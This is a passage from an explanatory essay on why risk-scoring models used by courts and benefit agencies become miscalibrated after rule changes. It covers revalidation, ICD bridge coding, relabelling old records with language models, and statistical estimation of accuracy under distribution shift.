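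Reminders could even make a tool's weights too small. The CPAT adds 5 points for having no phone. If a court starts sending text reminders, people with phones will miss fewer hearings and people without phones will get no help, so the gap between the two groups will grow. A reform that lowers some people's risk by a larger proportion than others' may change how the tool should rank them.

### A reform that raised missed-court rates

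New Mexico uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Its score for missing court runs from 1 to 6 and depends on whether the defendant has a pending charge, a past conviction, missed hearings in the last two years and missed hearings before that. Like the CPAT, the PSA has no item for what the court does to get people to come back.

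*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) checked the PSA on 22,387 felony cases from July 2017 to June 2023. People missed court in 11%, 16%, 24%, 30%, 38% and 45% of cases, from the lowest score to the highest. The AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 in an earlier study of cases up to March 2020. Results elsewhere have been similar or slightly better, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 in Kentucky across the PSA's different outcomes.

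So the ranking was moderately good, but the share of defendants who missed court had risen considerably. It was 19.7% for cases opened before the Covid lockdowns of March 2020, 29.7% for cases opened between then and May 2023, and 33.5% for cases opened after that.

Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was a rule change. In March 2022 the state's Supreme Court ordered courts to hold regular status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. The study counts 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. More hearings mean more chances to miss one. If a defendant has a chance q of missing any single hearing, and each hearing is independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one of n hearings is:

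1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A defendant with a 10% chance of missing each hearing has a 19% chance of missing at least one of two hearings, and a 34% chance of missing at least one of four. The defendant is as reliable as before, but a score that once corresponded to a 19% risk now corresponds to 34%. Someone with a 5% chance of missing each hearing goes from 10% to 19% and still ranks lower. The order would therefore have left the ranking roughly intact but made the old rates too low.

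It would also affect later scores, because if police arrest the same person again within two years, a missed status hearing counts as a missed hearing in the new score. As in Chicago, the features lag behind the label, and here the delay depends on when people are next arrested. Scores could therefore keep rising for some time after the missed-court rate had settled.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. It splits the cases at Covid dates, and the middle period begins two years before the order. Courts changed a great deal in those two years for other reasons. The last group doesn't help much either, because it includes only cases that opened after 5 May 2023 and closed by the end of June, so none lasted more than eight weeks. A better test would split the cases at March 2022 and exclude status hearings. If the remaining missed-court rate stayed near 20%,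 the order would explain most of the rise. The AUC pools all six years, so it can't show how well the PSA ranked people after the order.

Missed-court rates can also differ substantially between districts in New Mexico. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, studied 10,872 cases from two other judicial districts. Defendants with higher scores again missed court more often, with rates rising from 10% at the lowest score to 51.5% at the highest. But 35% of defendants missed court in the First District and only 21% in the Thirteenth, although both districts use the same scoring tool and are under the same state supreme court.

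Differences in the defendants' scores explain only part of the 14-point gap between the districts. Before Severson and colleagues narrowed the sample to cases with usable outcomes, the average score was 3.15 in the First District and 2.66 in the Thirteenth. In Bernalillo County, the rate of missed court rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra point of score, so a half-point difference would account for 3 or 4 points of the gap. The rest could come from court procedures, charging practices, record-keeping or the defendants themselves. For comparison, Colorado's projection and Denver's 2014 rates differ by about 8 points when applied to the 2015–16 mix of levels. Two places can easily differ by that much without reform in either.

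### Testing the scores again

Defenders of these tools accept that they can go out of date and say that courts should keep testing them. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, wrote in reply to the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had helped to build the CPAT but by 2020 wanted all such tools abolished. They argue that a judge will assess risk with or without a score, usually in a few minutes, and that decades of research have found statistical predictions more accurate than unaided human ones. The right comparison, in their view, is with the judge alone. They recommend retesting "at reasonable intervals" and fixing whatever has gone wrong, which they think is much easier to do with a formula than with a biased judge. (Austin works at the JFA Institute, the CPAT's other developer, so this is not a neutral party's view.)

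The comparison with judges somewhat weakens the zombie argument. Judges also learned what to expect from defendants under the old rules, and one who remembers years of missed court dates may overestimate the risk just as the model does. But a judge knows that the court has started sending reminders and can take this into account, whereas someone has to change the score to reflect them. None of the studies here compares how quickly judges and scores adjust to a reform.

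How much retesting helps depends on when it happens and what it measures. Severson and Ferguson report that the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies recommends a new validation every two to three years. Their own study came out in July 2024, over two years after the order on status hearings. In Colorado, the gap was over seven years, from the law in May 2013 to Terranova and Ward's final report in July 2020. A court on a three-year schedule could validate its tool, change its rules a month later and then use the wrong rates for almost three years. It would do better to retest whenever the rules change.

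The test also has to include calibration. If reminders halved every defendant's risk, a tool could still have an acceptable AUC while its probabilities were twice as high as they should be. A court can catch this by comparing the missed-court rate at each score before and after the change, as long as it counts missed hearings the same way both times. Most of the attention in this field goes to AUC, and Desmarais and colleagues mainly defend the tools on how well they predict and whether they lead to more detention.

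## What can old records show before the new rules produce results?

A court that retests its scores on the day a rule changes has no new outcomes to test them against, but it can often work out how years of old cases would have come out under the new rules. Sometimes this takes only arithmetic. When SNAP's error tolerance rose by a dollar, any state that had kept the dollar amount of each error could have quickly relabelled all its old cases. Most rule changes are harder to apply to old cases, because the files use the old categories and often leave out facts that matter only under the new rules.

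### Matching old categories to new ones

Some of the best-documented crosswalks between old and new categories come from death statistics. Every death in the United States gets a code for its underlying cause, taken from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). For deaths from 1999 onwards, the country replaced the ninth edition, ICD-9, which had about 5,000 categories, with ICD-10, which has about 8,000. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, describe the changes, and Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, print a crosswalk for 113 groups of causes. An agency is likely to meet all of these kinds of match:

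| Match | Example | What the old code reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One to one | Measles keeps a category of its own | The new category |
| Many to one | Three codes for essential hypertension become one | The new category |
| One to many | One code for heart attacks becomes six, by site | Only that one of the six applies |
| No old counterpart | Unspecified acute lower respiratory infection | Nothing |

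When new rules split an old category into several, old records can still be labeled if all the new categories get the same label. Chicago replaced its old item for food temperature with several new ones. We need to know which one a 2016 citation belongs to only if some of them count as priority violations and others don't.

Suppose the county's old files have a single code for "income wrong". Under the new rules, reporting a pay rise late is no longer an error, but leaving out overtime is. The old code doesn't separate late reports from other mistakes, and no old code covers overtime. The county's crosswalk therefore carries every old verdict over unchanged. If auditors went back to the 1,000 applications and decided each one properly under the new rules, they might find this:

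| | Wrong under the new rules | Right under the new rules | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk gives "wrong" | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Crosswalk gives "right" | 48 | 792 | 840 |
| All | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The total of 160 wrong payments is exactly right, and the crosswalk has the correct label for 90% of applications. But 40 of the 48 late reports came from applicants with irregular income, and all 48 overtime errors came from wage earners. This is what the county would conclude about its model:

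| | With crosswalk labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments among those scored 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong payments among those scored 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The crosswalk makes a nearly useless model look unchanged, but matching errors can also make a good model look bad. If the model still had its AUC of 0.68 and the crosswalk made just as many errors, but they were unrelated to the score, the county would measure an AUC of about 0.61. So an agency needs to know which cases its crosswalk gets wrong as well as how many.

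### Classifying the same cases twice

The direct way to find out is double coding, also called bridge coding, in which staff or software classify the same cases under both sets of rules. For the ICD change, Anderson and colleagues took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and gave them ICD-10 codes as well. Their first results covered 1,852,671 certificates, 80% of that year's deaths. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

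C = deaths assigned to the cause under the new rules / deaths assigned to it under the old rules

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.698. Pneumonia often kills patients who already have another illness, and ICD-10 has a broader rule for assigning such deaths to the earlier illness. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.554, mostly because "Alzheimer's-type dementia" was under a different heading in ICD-9.

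Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7% between 1998 and 1999, from 91,871 to 63,686, but the change in rules accounts for nearly all of that drop. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.698, gives 64,144, the number to expect if only the rules had changed. The actual 1999 figure was only 0.7% lower.

A ratio near 1 can mislead, as the county's total did. Richardson (2006), in *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, counted how individual deaths moved between categories, using a later, nearly complete version of the same data. Malnutrition had 3,507 deaths under the old rules and 3,535 under the new ones, a ratio of 1.01. Only 2,492 deaths were in both groups, so the old codes identified just 70% of the deaths that the new rules assign to malnutrition. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* reports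 that old and new versions of a list of serious childhood illnesses gave similar totals on the 1996 deaths, with ratios between 0.95 and 1.05. Those ratios suggest that the totals are comparable, but they don't show whether both versions picked out the same children.

An overall ratio can also be wrong for every group within it. The county's overall ratio is 1.00, but it is 0.5 for applicants with irregular income and 1.5 for wage earners. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that its ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, because people in different groups die of different causes. To check a model, an agency needs a separate ratio for each range of scores.

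A ratio can also go out of date when the mix of cases changes. Between 1996 and 1998, doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more and more death certificates, a diagnosis that counts as Alzheimer's disease only under ICD-10. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio had grown to at least 1.69 by 1998 and might be 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. A county that double-codes three-year-old applications could be wrong by a similar margin.

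Officials may also change how they read the new rule. ICD-10 counts a crash as a motor vehicle accident only if the death certificate makes clear that a motor vehicle was involved, which gave a ratio of 0.853. American officials then decided that a crash on a highway or road met this requirement, and the ratio rose to 0.975, removing most of the rule's apparent effect. Agencies often issue such clarifications in the first months after a change, so it makes sense to keep the double-coded files and recode the affected ones.

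Records that are hard to code need particular care, because leaving them out can bias the results. Software had rejected about a fifth of the 1996 certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when the first results came out. Anderson and colleagues thought that leaving out the rest was unlikely to bias the ratios seriously. They were right about pneumonia, for which Richardson's fuller counts give almost the same ratio. But the ratio for deaths from falls dropped from 0.84 to 0.77, though corrections to the software may explain part of the difference. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* suggests there may have been a similar problem in Italy and Canada, where the records left out were probably the hardest to code.

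Another agency's ratio is not a reliable substitute for calculating one's own. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* notes that ratios for the same ICD change vary between countries, probably because coders interpret the rules differently and the broad categories contain different mixes of deaths.

The county could do its own double coding on a small scale. Staff would decide a sample of 300 audited files from each score group under the new rules, without seeing the old verdicts. That would be enough to notice that the 40% group was now at about 20%.

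Crosswalked records cause another problem when an agency mixes them with new ones to retrain a model. Richardson calculated that if all the deaths in one group had old codes and all those in another had new codes, the first group's relative risk of dying from kidney failure would come out 28% too low. For lung cancer, which the two editions define in nearly the same way, the distortion is at most about 2%. The county would face a distortion like the one for kidney failure if self-employed people began applying only recently, because most of their records would then follow the new rules. A model might associate self-employment with more errors when only the definition of an error had changed.

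Translating a model's features may be safer than translating its label. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* compares two models that predict deaths among heart patients, one using ICD-9 records and the other ICD-10. Their AUCs were 0.784 and 0.788, but death means the same thing in every edition. Chicago's new food code changed both the label and a feature, past violations, so similarly close performance could not be assumed there.

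### Relabelling old files with a language model

Many agencies keep written narratives that contain more information than their codes. Chicago's public inspection records, for example, include the inspector's account of each violation. Double coding by hand is slow, but a language model can read thousands of these accounts along with the new rule and propose a new label for each. However, the model may apply the old meaning of a familiar category even if the new rule defines it differently.

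*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the definitions they are given by swapping the definitions of categories used to label news reports and party manifestos. For instance, the label "rally" might come with the definition of a march. Across three sets of texts, a small model, Mistral-7B, followed the swapped definition in only 3% to 13% of cases and kept the original label in 21% to 56%. Most of the other answers matched neither. After further training on texts that people had labelled under the original definitions, two small models kept the original labels more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but followed the new definitions little more than before.

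These figures are probably too pessimistic for an agency using one of the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The test is also unlike most real rule changes, since legislators rarely swap the meanings of two words. Still, the results suggest that a model given old decisions as examples may keep applying the old rule. Showing the model similar past cases usually made it more accurate under the original definitions, but on the two tasks with large gains, copying the most common label among those cases achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to fit the swapped definitions, the model followed the new definitions much more often.

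So the county should write its examples by hand under the new rules and remove the old verdict from each file before the model reads it. Giving changed categories names that staff have never used may also help.

The wording of the rule matters as much as the choice of model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 language models labelled the same texts before and after the researchers clarified the instructions. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Several recent models then agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, at 0.54 to 0.64, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

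Experienced staff also know things that the written rule leaves out. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes instructions for labelling political statements. The original team reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while other people who had only the written text reached about 0.43. No one has experience applying a law that took effect last week, so the county's auditors may disagree with each other as much as with the model.

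Tai and Li's own tests show why an overall accuracy figure isn't enough. Their model sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. When it labelled a report as a government attack on civilians, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 46% of the reports in that category. It would therefore have counted about 54 such attacks for every 100 in the sample. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) found that ChatGPT made the opposite error when labelling summaries of court cases, using the category "Law and Crime" more often than human coders did. Either error would shift the base rate in a relabelled history, and would also distort the deployed system's AUC if it were more common at some scores than at others.

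The remedy is to have people independently label a random sample of files. The sample should cover every score range and include files that the model labelled "right". Statisticians can use it to correct the model's totals. Tai and Li recommend using one sample to improve the instructions and a separate one for the final check. For each recurring disagreement in the first sample, they read five to ten documents and ask whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the human label was wrong, the rule was badly worded, or the rule left a real question open. They rewrite the instructions only when the rule was badly worded. An agency should send open questions to whoever has the authority to interpret the law.

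The final check should use the same instructions and model as the full run. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) warns that agreement reached under carefully engineered conditions may not hold in routine use.

Even a good human sample misses mistakes that people and the model share. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates labelling with a definition of protest that fails to exclude violent events. The simulated people and the simulated model both count violent events as protests, so they agree closely and are both wrong. This result is built into the simulation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a county memo could leave out an exemption, and then auditors and the model would both ignore it.

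### Replaying past cases under the new decision rule

Once old cases have new labels, an agency can replay them. It takes each case as it stood on the day of the decision, converts the features to the new categories, runs the model and applies the new decision rule. Chicago's 2014 test was a simple replay that changed only the order of visits.

A replay is most trustworthy for questions that don't depend on outcomes. If the county decides that staff must recheck every household with a disabled member, evaluators can use last year's applications to count the additional rechecks and identify whose payments would be delayed. Estimating how many errors staff would catch is harder, because the new rule may select applications that nobody checked or audited last year, and those have no labels showing whether they contained errors.

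It is harder still when the decision changes the outcome. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, study employment offices that use a risk score to decide who gets a place on a training course. They prove that, under five assumptions, records from before the new system are enough to predict results after it:

P_post(Y | A) = Σ P_pre(Y | A, X, D) × P_pre(X | A) × P_post(D | A, X)

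Y is the outcome (here, long-term unemployment), A is a group such as women, X is the person's other features, and D is the decision. "Pre" and "post" mean before and after the change, and the sum runs over every combination of features and decisions. The formula takes how each type of person fared after each decision in the past and weights it by how common that type is and how often the new system will make that decision for them.

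A made-up office with places for 20% of its jobseekers shows how this works:

| | Share of jobseekers | Long-term unemployed without a course | Long-term unemployed with a course | Got a course before | Will get a course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work experience | 60% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| No recent experience | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

Under the old system, 39.8% of jobseekers became long-term unemployed. The formula predicts 38% under the new one, with no more places than before. Only the last column contains new information, which the office can take directly from the proposed rule.

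The prediction is only as good as the assumptions, and a rule change can break most of them:

| Assumption | What it requires | A rule change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Each person's recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision they got | The "course" in the records now covers something different |
| Unconfoundedness | The features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome | Staff may now override the score for reasons they don't record |
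| No unprecedented decisions | The old system sometimes made each decision that the new one will make for that type of person | People who were always exempt now face a penalty |
| Stable effects | People of a given type would have the same outcomes after a given decision as before | The law redefines the outcome, or a court starts sending reminders |
| No feedback | The mix of people stays the same | A higher income limit brings in new applicants |

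A rule that changes only who gets which decision can leave all five intact, and the formula was designed for this case. The agency can also correct for some other changes. If the law redefines the outcome, the agency can relabel its old cases and use the new labels in the first term. If the mix of applicants changes, it can replace the second term as soon as new applications arrive, as long as the old records contain enough people of each type. It can't use the old records to correct for a change in how people respond to a decision.

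Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that a recession would break several assumptions at once. They don't regard this as a threat, because they want to know what the new system would do if everything else stayed the same. But the problem is serious for an agency that has to decide whether to keep its model, because it needs to know what will happen when other conditions change too.

They applied the method to Swiss records from 2003, using half of a sample of 64,296 unemployed people for the simulation. Austria had proposed concentrating help on people with middling risk scores because it thought courses would do little for the others. In the simulation, Austria's approach was no more efficient than Flanders's practice of putting people at the highest risk first. They also had to guess how caseworkers would use a score, so they ran two versions. In one, caseworkers sent each person to the most effective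 course with a free place, and in the other they picked among the available courses at random. The real result should lie between the two, and any agency whose staff can ignore the model could report a range in the same way.

Nobody has compared these predictions with real outcomes. When the study came out, Swiss caseworkers still assigned people at their own discretion, so a new system had not yet produced results to check the predictions against.

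### What old records leave out

The new SNAP work rules are an example of what replaying old records can't show. A state can use its old files to count the veterans and homeless people who lost their exemption from the time limit. But those files contain no veteran who was subject to the limit because of the new law, so the state can't use them to tell how many would find work, lose benefits or make mistakes on the extra paperwork. Records of other adults who faced the limit are a poor substitute if homelessness itself makes the paperwork harder. The state also has no files on people who never applied under the old rules.

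A replay also holds behaviour fixed. Relabelling the county's old applications shows how the error rate changes when a late report no longer counts as an error. But tenants who know that lateness is now harmless may report even later, and some may forget to report at all. The old records would not include those extra mistakes. Comparing the relabelled records with the first real results could later help separate the effect of the new definition from the effect of changed behaviour.

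Unrecorded facts are sometimes easier to deal with, because the agency can work out how much they might matter. Old records are usually more useful for evaluating a looser rule than a stricter one. A Chicago inspector who cited soup at 137°F probably wrote down the temperature, so a researcher can cancel that violation under the new limit of 135°F. But an inspector in 2016 had no reason to note that a bar lacked a hand sink the code didn't yet require. If a crosswalk treats the missing note as compliance, every stricter requirement will appear to have no effect.

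A range is more honest than a single estimate when the old files are incomplete. Of the county's 800 wage earners, 72 had payment errors that still count under the new rules. Suppose another 200 of them had jobs where overtime was possible, but their files don't mention it. The group's error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 200 left out overtime, to 34%, if all of them did. Applicants with irregular income now have an error rate of 20%, so the model ranks the two groups correctly at the low end of the range and backwards at the high end. The county could narrow the range considerably before the first new application arrives by asking employers for the payslips of 50 of the 200, chosen at random.

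## What can new cases show before their outcomes are known?

New applications start arriving on the day a rule takes effect, and they reflect how people respond to it, which old records can't. After a month the county has 1,000 of them, each with features and a score, but none has a label yet because auditors need time to examine them. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled cases like these. Each method depends on an assumption about what the rule change did not affect.

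### Reweighting old cases

Suppose the county has raised its income limit, and people with irregular income now make up 50% of applicants instead of 20%. If cases with the same features have the same chance of an error as before (covariate shift), the old audited applications still show how well the model does on each type of applicant. The county only has to count each type in its new proportion. This is called importance weighting. Each old case gets a weight, and the estimated error on new cases is the weighted average of the model's errors on old ones:

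w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Error_new = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ

An old application with irregular income gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one with a steady wage gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 80 wrong payments in the first group then count as 200, and the 80 in the second count as 50. The county can therefore predict a base rate of 25% and a sensitivity of 80% before auditing any new applications. Both figures are correct under covariate shift.

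The price is precision, because a few old cases may have to stand in for many new ones. The effective sample size is the number of ordinary, equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

After reweighting, the county's 1,000 old applications have an effective sample size of 640. Suppose a neighbouring county also has 1,000 old applications, 900 from wage earners and 100 from people with irregular income, and a rule change shifts the mix to 10% wage earners and 90% people with irregular income. The weights are 0.11 for wage earners and 9 for the others. They add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 8,111, or about 123. This county could estimate an error rate of 37% to within about 3 percentage points with 1,000 ordinary cases, but only to within about 9 points with the equivalent of 123.

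Importance weighting fails completely for types of applicants that the old records don't contain. This makes it hard to use after an income limit is raised, because hardly any past applicants had incomes in the newly eligible range.

Real models have too many features for anyone to count every type of case. A common solution is to train a second model to tell old cases from new ones and use its odds that a case is new as the weight. These weights can be erratic, with a handful of cases dominating the result. Amoukou and colleagues avoid estimating the full ratio. Their method, Entropic Projection Alignment, divides each feature and the model's own score into ten ranges, then looks for weights that give the old cases the same share in every range as the new ones. Many sets of weights would do this, and the method picks the set closest to equal weights. The solution has a simple form:

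wᵢ ∝ exp(ξ₁φ₁(xᵢ) + … + ξₖφₖ(xᵢ))

Each φ is 1 if the case falls in a given range and 0 otherwise, and the method adjusts the numbers ξ until the shares of cases in each range match. Matching averages alone would not be enough, because a model with a cut-off at $2,500 treats monthly incomes of $1,900 and $2,100 differently from incomes of $1,000 and $3,000, although both pairs average $2,000.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on 292 artificial shifts, which they made by splitting three public datasets on one feature at a time. Its estimates of the model's error were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 1.5 to 3 points for estimates that used weights from a model that distinguishes old cases from new ones. The method detected 77% of the shifts that made the predictions worse and gave a false alarm on 6% of the others. A harder test used US Census data from different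 states and years, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Where the model's error had risen by 24 to 34 points, the method's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, and those of three rival methods were off by 16 to 19. The model did worse in all of these Census comparisons, so they can't be used to measure the method's false alarm rate.

### Old labels that cover only some cases

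The county's full audit gave it a label for every application in one month. Most agencies have labels only for the cases their staff chose to check, and a reweighted sample of those cases is still a sample of what staff chose. Ulichney and Coston correct for the new mix and the selective labels together:

Error_new = average over old cases of [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × [D / π(x)] × error

D is 1 if a case has a label and 0 if it doesn't, and π(x) is the share of old cases of the same type that have a label. If a type of application has become twice as common and staff used to check one in four applications of that type, each checked case counts as eight cases.

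Multiplying two weights makes the estimate even less stable, so Ulichney and Coston also use the features to predict the size of the model's error on each new case, then correct that prediction using the weighted old cases. The remaining bias depends on the product of the mistakes in the predictions and the weights, so if each is off by 10%, the result is off by roughly 1%.

They tried this on records from American intensive-care units, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. One experiment used real patients with simulated outcomes, so that they could check the estimates, and hid about 70% of the labels at the first hospital. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, though at one the results varied too much to determine which method had the lowest overall error. Another experiment used real laboratory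 results, such as a marker of heart damage, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Those estimates can't be checked, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found.

The method assumes that staff chose cases at random or using only recorded features. A caseworker who rechecks an application because the applicant sounded nervous on the phone breaks this assumption, and nobody can detect this from the data. Every type of case must also have had some chance of being labeled. The county's normal practice doesn't meet this condition, since staff recheck every application above the threshold and none below it. Weighting can't make up for wage earners whom nobody checked, so the county would need to audit some low-scoring applications at random. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a change in P(Y|X), their estimator and all the estimators they compared it with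 became more biased as the change grew.

### Working out the new base rate

Importance weighting gives the wrong answer if the county drops its penalty for late reporting and wrong payments double. Under label shift, the model still flags the same share of wrong payments (its true-positive rate, or sensitivity) and the same share of right ones (its false-positive rate). Only the balance between the two groups has changed, and the county can work it out from the share of applications that the model flags. If b is the new base rate:

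flagged share = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

b = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a model flags 70% of wrong payments and 20% of right ones, and it flags 35% of new applications, the base rate of wrong payments is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 30%. The county's model flags 50% of wrong payments and 14.3% of right ones. After the penalty ends, it flags 25.7% of applications, which gives a base rate of 32%.

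This calculation is imprecise when the model is weak. The flagged share among 1,000 applications is uncertain by about 3 points either way, and dividing by 0.357 turns that into almost 8 points. The calculation does provide a partial check on its own assumption, because the flagged share should lie between the two rates if the assumption holds. If a model with rates of 70% and 20% flagged only 15% of new applications, the formula would give a base rate of −10%. With 1,000 applications, that is too far below zero to be chance, so the county would know that something other than the base rate had changed.

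Once the county has the new base rate, it can correct each score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base rate's odds to the old base rate's odds. Here the ratio is (0.32/0.68) / (0.16/0.84), or about 2.5, so a score of 40% becomes 62% and 10% becomes 22%.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes another standard method, which uses the scores instead of a count of flags. It starts from the old base rate, averages the new cases' scores to get a better estimate, corrects every score for that estimate and averages again. For the county, the estimate goes from 16% to 17.7% to 19.3% and eventually settles at 32%. This method tends to be more accurate than counting flags, but only if the original scores are well calibrated. The paper also proposes a version that is less sensitive to calibration. It updates the base rate one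 case at a time, from the most confident prediction to the least. This version beat the standard method on pictures of handwritten digits and small photographs, with base rates that the researchers had altered.

*Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives an example in which the label-shift assumption is easy to believe. The common causes of death differ between hospitals and homes, but a person dying of a given disease probably has similar symptoms in either place. The assumption is harder to believe in the county's case, since people who report late because the penalty has gone may be quite unlike those who used to make mistakes.

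### Using the model's own confidence

The county could get a quicker estimate of accuracy on new applications by averaging the model's confidence in its predictions. If the model gives a 10% chance that a payment is wrong, it predicts that the payment is right, with 90% confidence. This method works when the scores are calibrated, because average confidence then equals expected accuracy.

Many models are somewhat overconfident, and researchers have found ways to allow for it. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes one called difference of confidence, which assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. A model with 85% accuracy on old cases, whose average confidence drops from 90% to 82%, would have an estimated accuracy of 77% on new cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg,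 Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a confidence threshold instead. If the model was wrong on 12% of old cases, the method finds the confidence level that 12% of old cases fell below, say 70%. If 20% of new cases fall below 70%, the estimated error rate on new cases is 20%. In tests on images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

All of these estimates depend on the link between confidence and accuracy staying the same after the change, and it often doesn't. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on old data frequently lose their calibration under covariate shift, where only the mix of cases changes. Van Amsterdam proved that a perfectly calibrated model keeps its calibration under such a shift, but the proof applies to a model whose score is right for every combination of features, and real models are usually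 right only on average. Suppose a model gives 20% to both tenants and lodgers, when the true rates are 10% and 30%. The score looks perfectly calibrated when there are equal numbers of each, but it is too low on average if a rule change brings in mostly lodgers.

Concept shift is more harmful because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, a model can stay confident in predictions that have become wrong. After the county simplified one form and complicated the other, the average score was still 16%, but 27% of payments were wrong.

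*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates an image classifier's error rate by comparing its predictions with those of a large general-purpose model trained on far more varied pictures. The estimates missed the true error rate by 6.53 points on average, against 6.72 for the next best method. With a different general-purpose model, the miss rose to 7.32 points, so the choice of second model mattered more than the gain over older methods. An outside model may also be unreliable on a benefit rule that changed last month, since most of its training data about the programme would describe the old rule.

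### When the outcome and a few features change together

Rule changes often affect one group more than others. If the late-reporting penalty had mattered mostly to self-employed people, dropping it would raise their error rate and leave everyone else's alone. That is neither covariate shift nor label shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call it sparse joint shift. They assume that the outcome and a few features may change together in any way, while the remaining features look the same as before among cases that share those few features and the outcome:

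P_new(other features | few features, Y) = P_old(other features | few features, Y)

If the county knew that self-employment was the feature involved, it could roughly solve the flagged-share equation separately for self-employed and other applicants. The method also has to identify the features involved, so it searches for weights that make the old applications resemble the new ones and that depend on only the outcome and a few features.

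Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether people will test positive for Covid-19. In the original data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. The researchers then simulated a variant that raised the rate to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for a method that assumed label shift and 1.6 for one that assumed covariate shift.

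The method works only if the remaining features differ clearly enough between outcomes and groups. If more than half of the features change along with the outcome, too little stays fixed to give a unique answer. The method also does worse on large shifts than its first results suggested. On Census data from different states and years, Chen and colleagues' two versions had typical errors of 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the older methods. In Amoukou and colleagues' Census test, which included the same two versions as rival methods, they missed by 16 and 19 points when the model had become much worse. The studies measured error differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an estimator with a small published error may not do as well after a major reform.

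### Two worlds with the same applications

Imagine that some time after a rule change, 300 of the county's 1,000 new applicants have irregular income, up from 200. Here are two worlds in which that could happen:

| | World A: different people apply | World B: people make more mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Steady / irregular applicants | 700 / 300 | 700 / 300 |
| Wrong payments among those scored 10% | 10% | 31% |
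| Wrong payments among those scored 40% | 40% | 73% |
| Base rate | 19% | 44% |
| Applications that the threshold sorts correctly | 75% | 70% |
| Wrong payments below the threshold | 70 | 220 |

World A is an example of covariate shift, and World B is an example of label shift. The county receives the same applications with the same scores in both, so any method that uses only old records and new applications must give the same answer in both. Importance weighting gives 19%, which is right in World A but far too low in World B. The flagged-share formula gives 44%, which is right only in World B.

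Garg and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Unless we assume something about the model itself, we can work out its accuracy on new cases only if the old data, the new features and our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X). So no method can work for every kind of shift. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), collecting more unlabelled cases gives a more precise picture of the features but can't reveal which process produced the labels. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example of two situations that differ only in how the new cases are labelled, and no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data can tell them apart.

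The county can still use what it knows about the rule. If only the income limit changed, World A is much more plausible. The county can also get a few labels by auditing 30 randomly chosen low-scoring applications, which should turn up about 3 wrong payments in World A and about 9 in World B.

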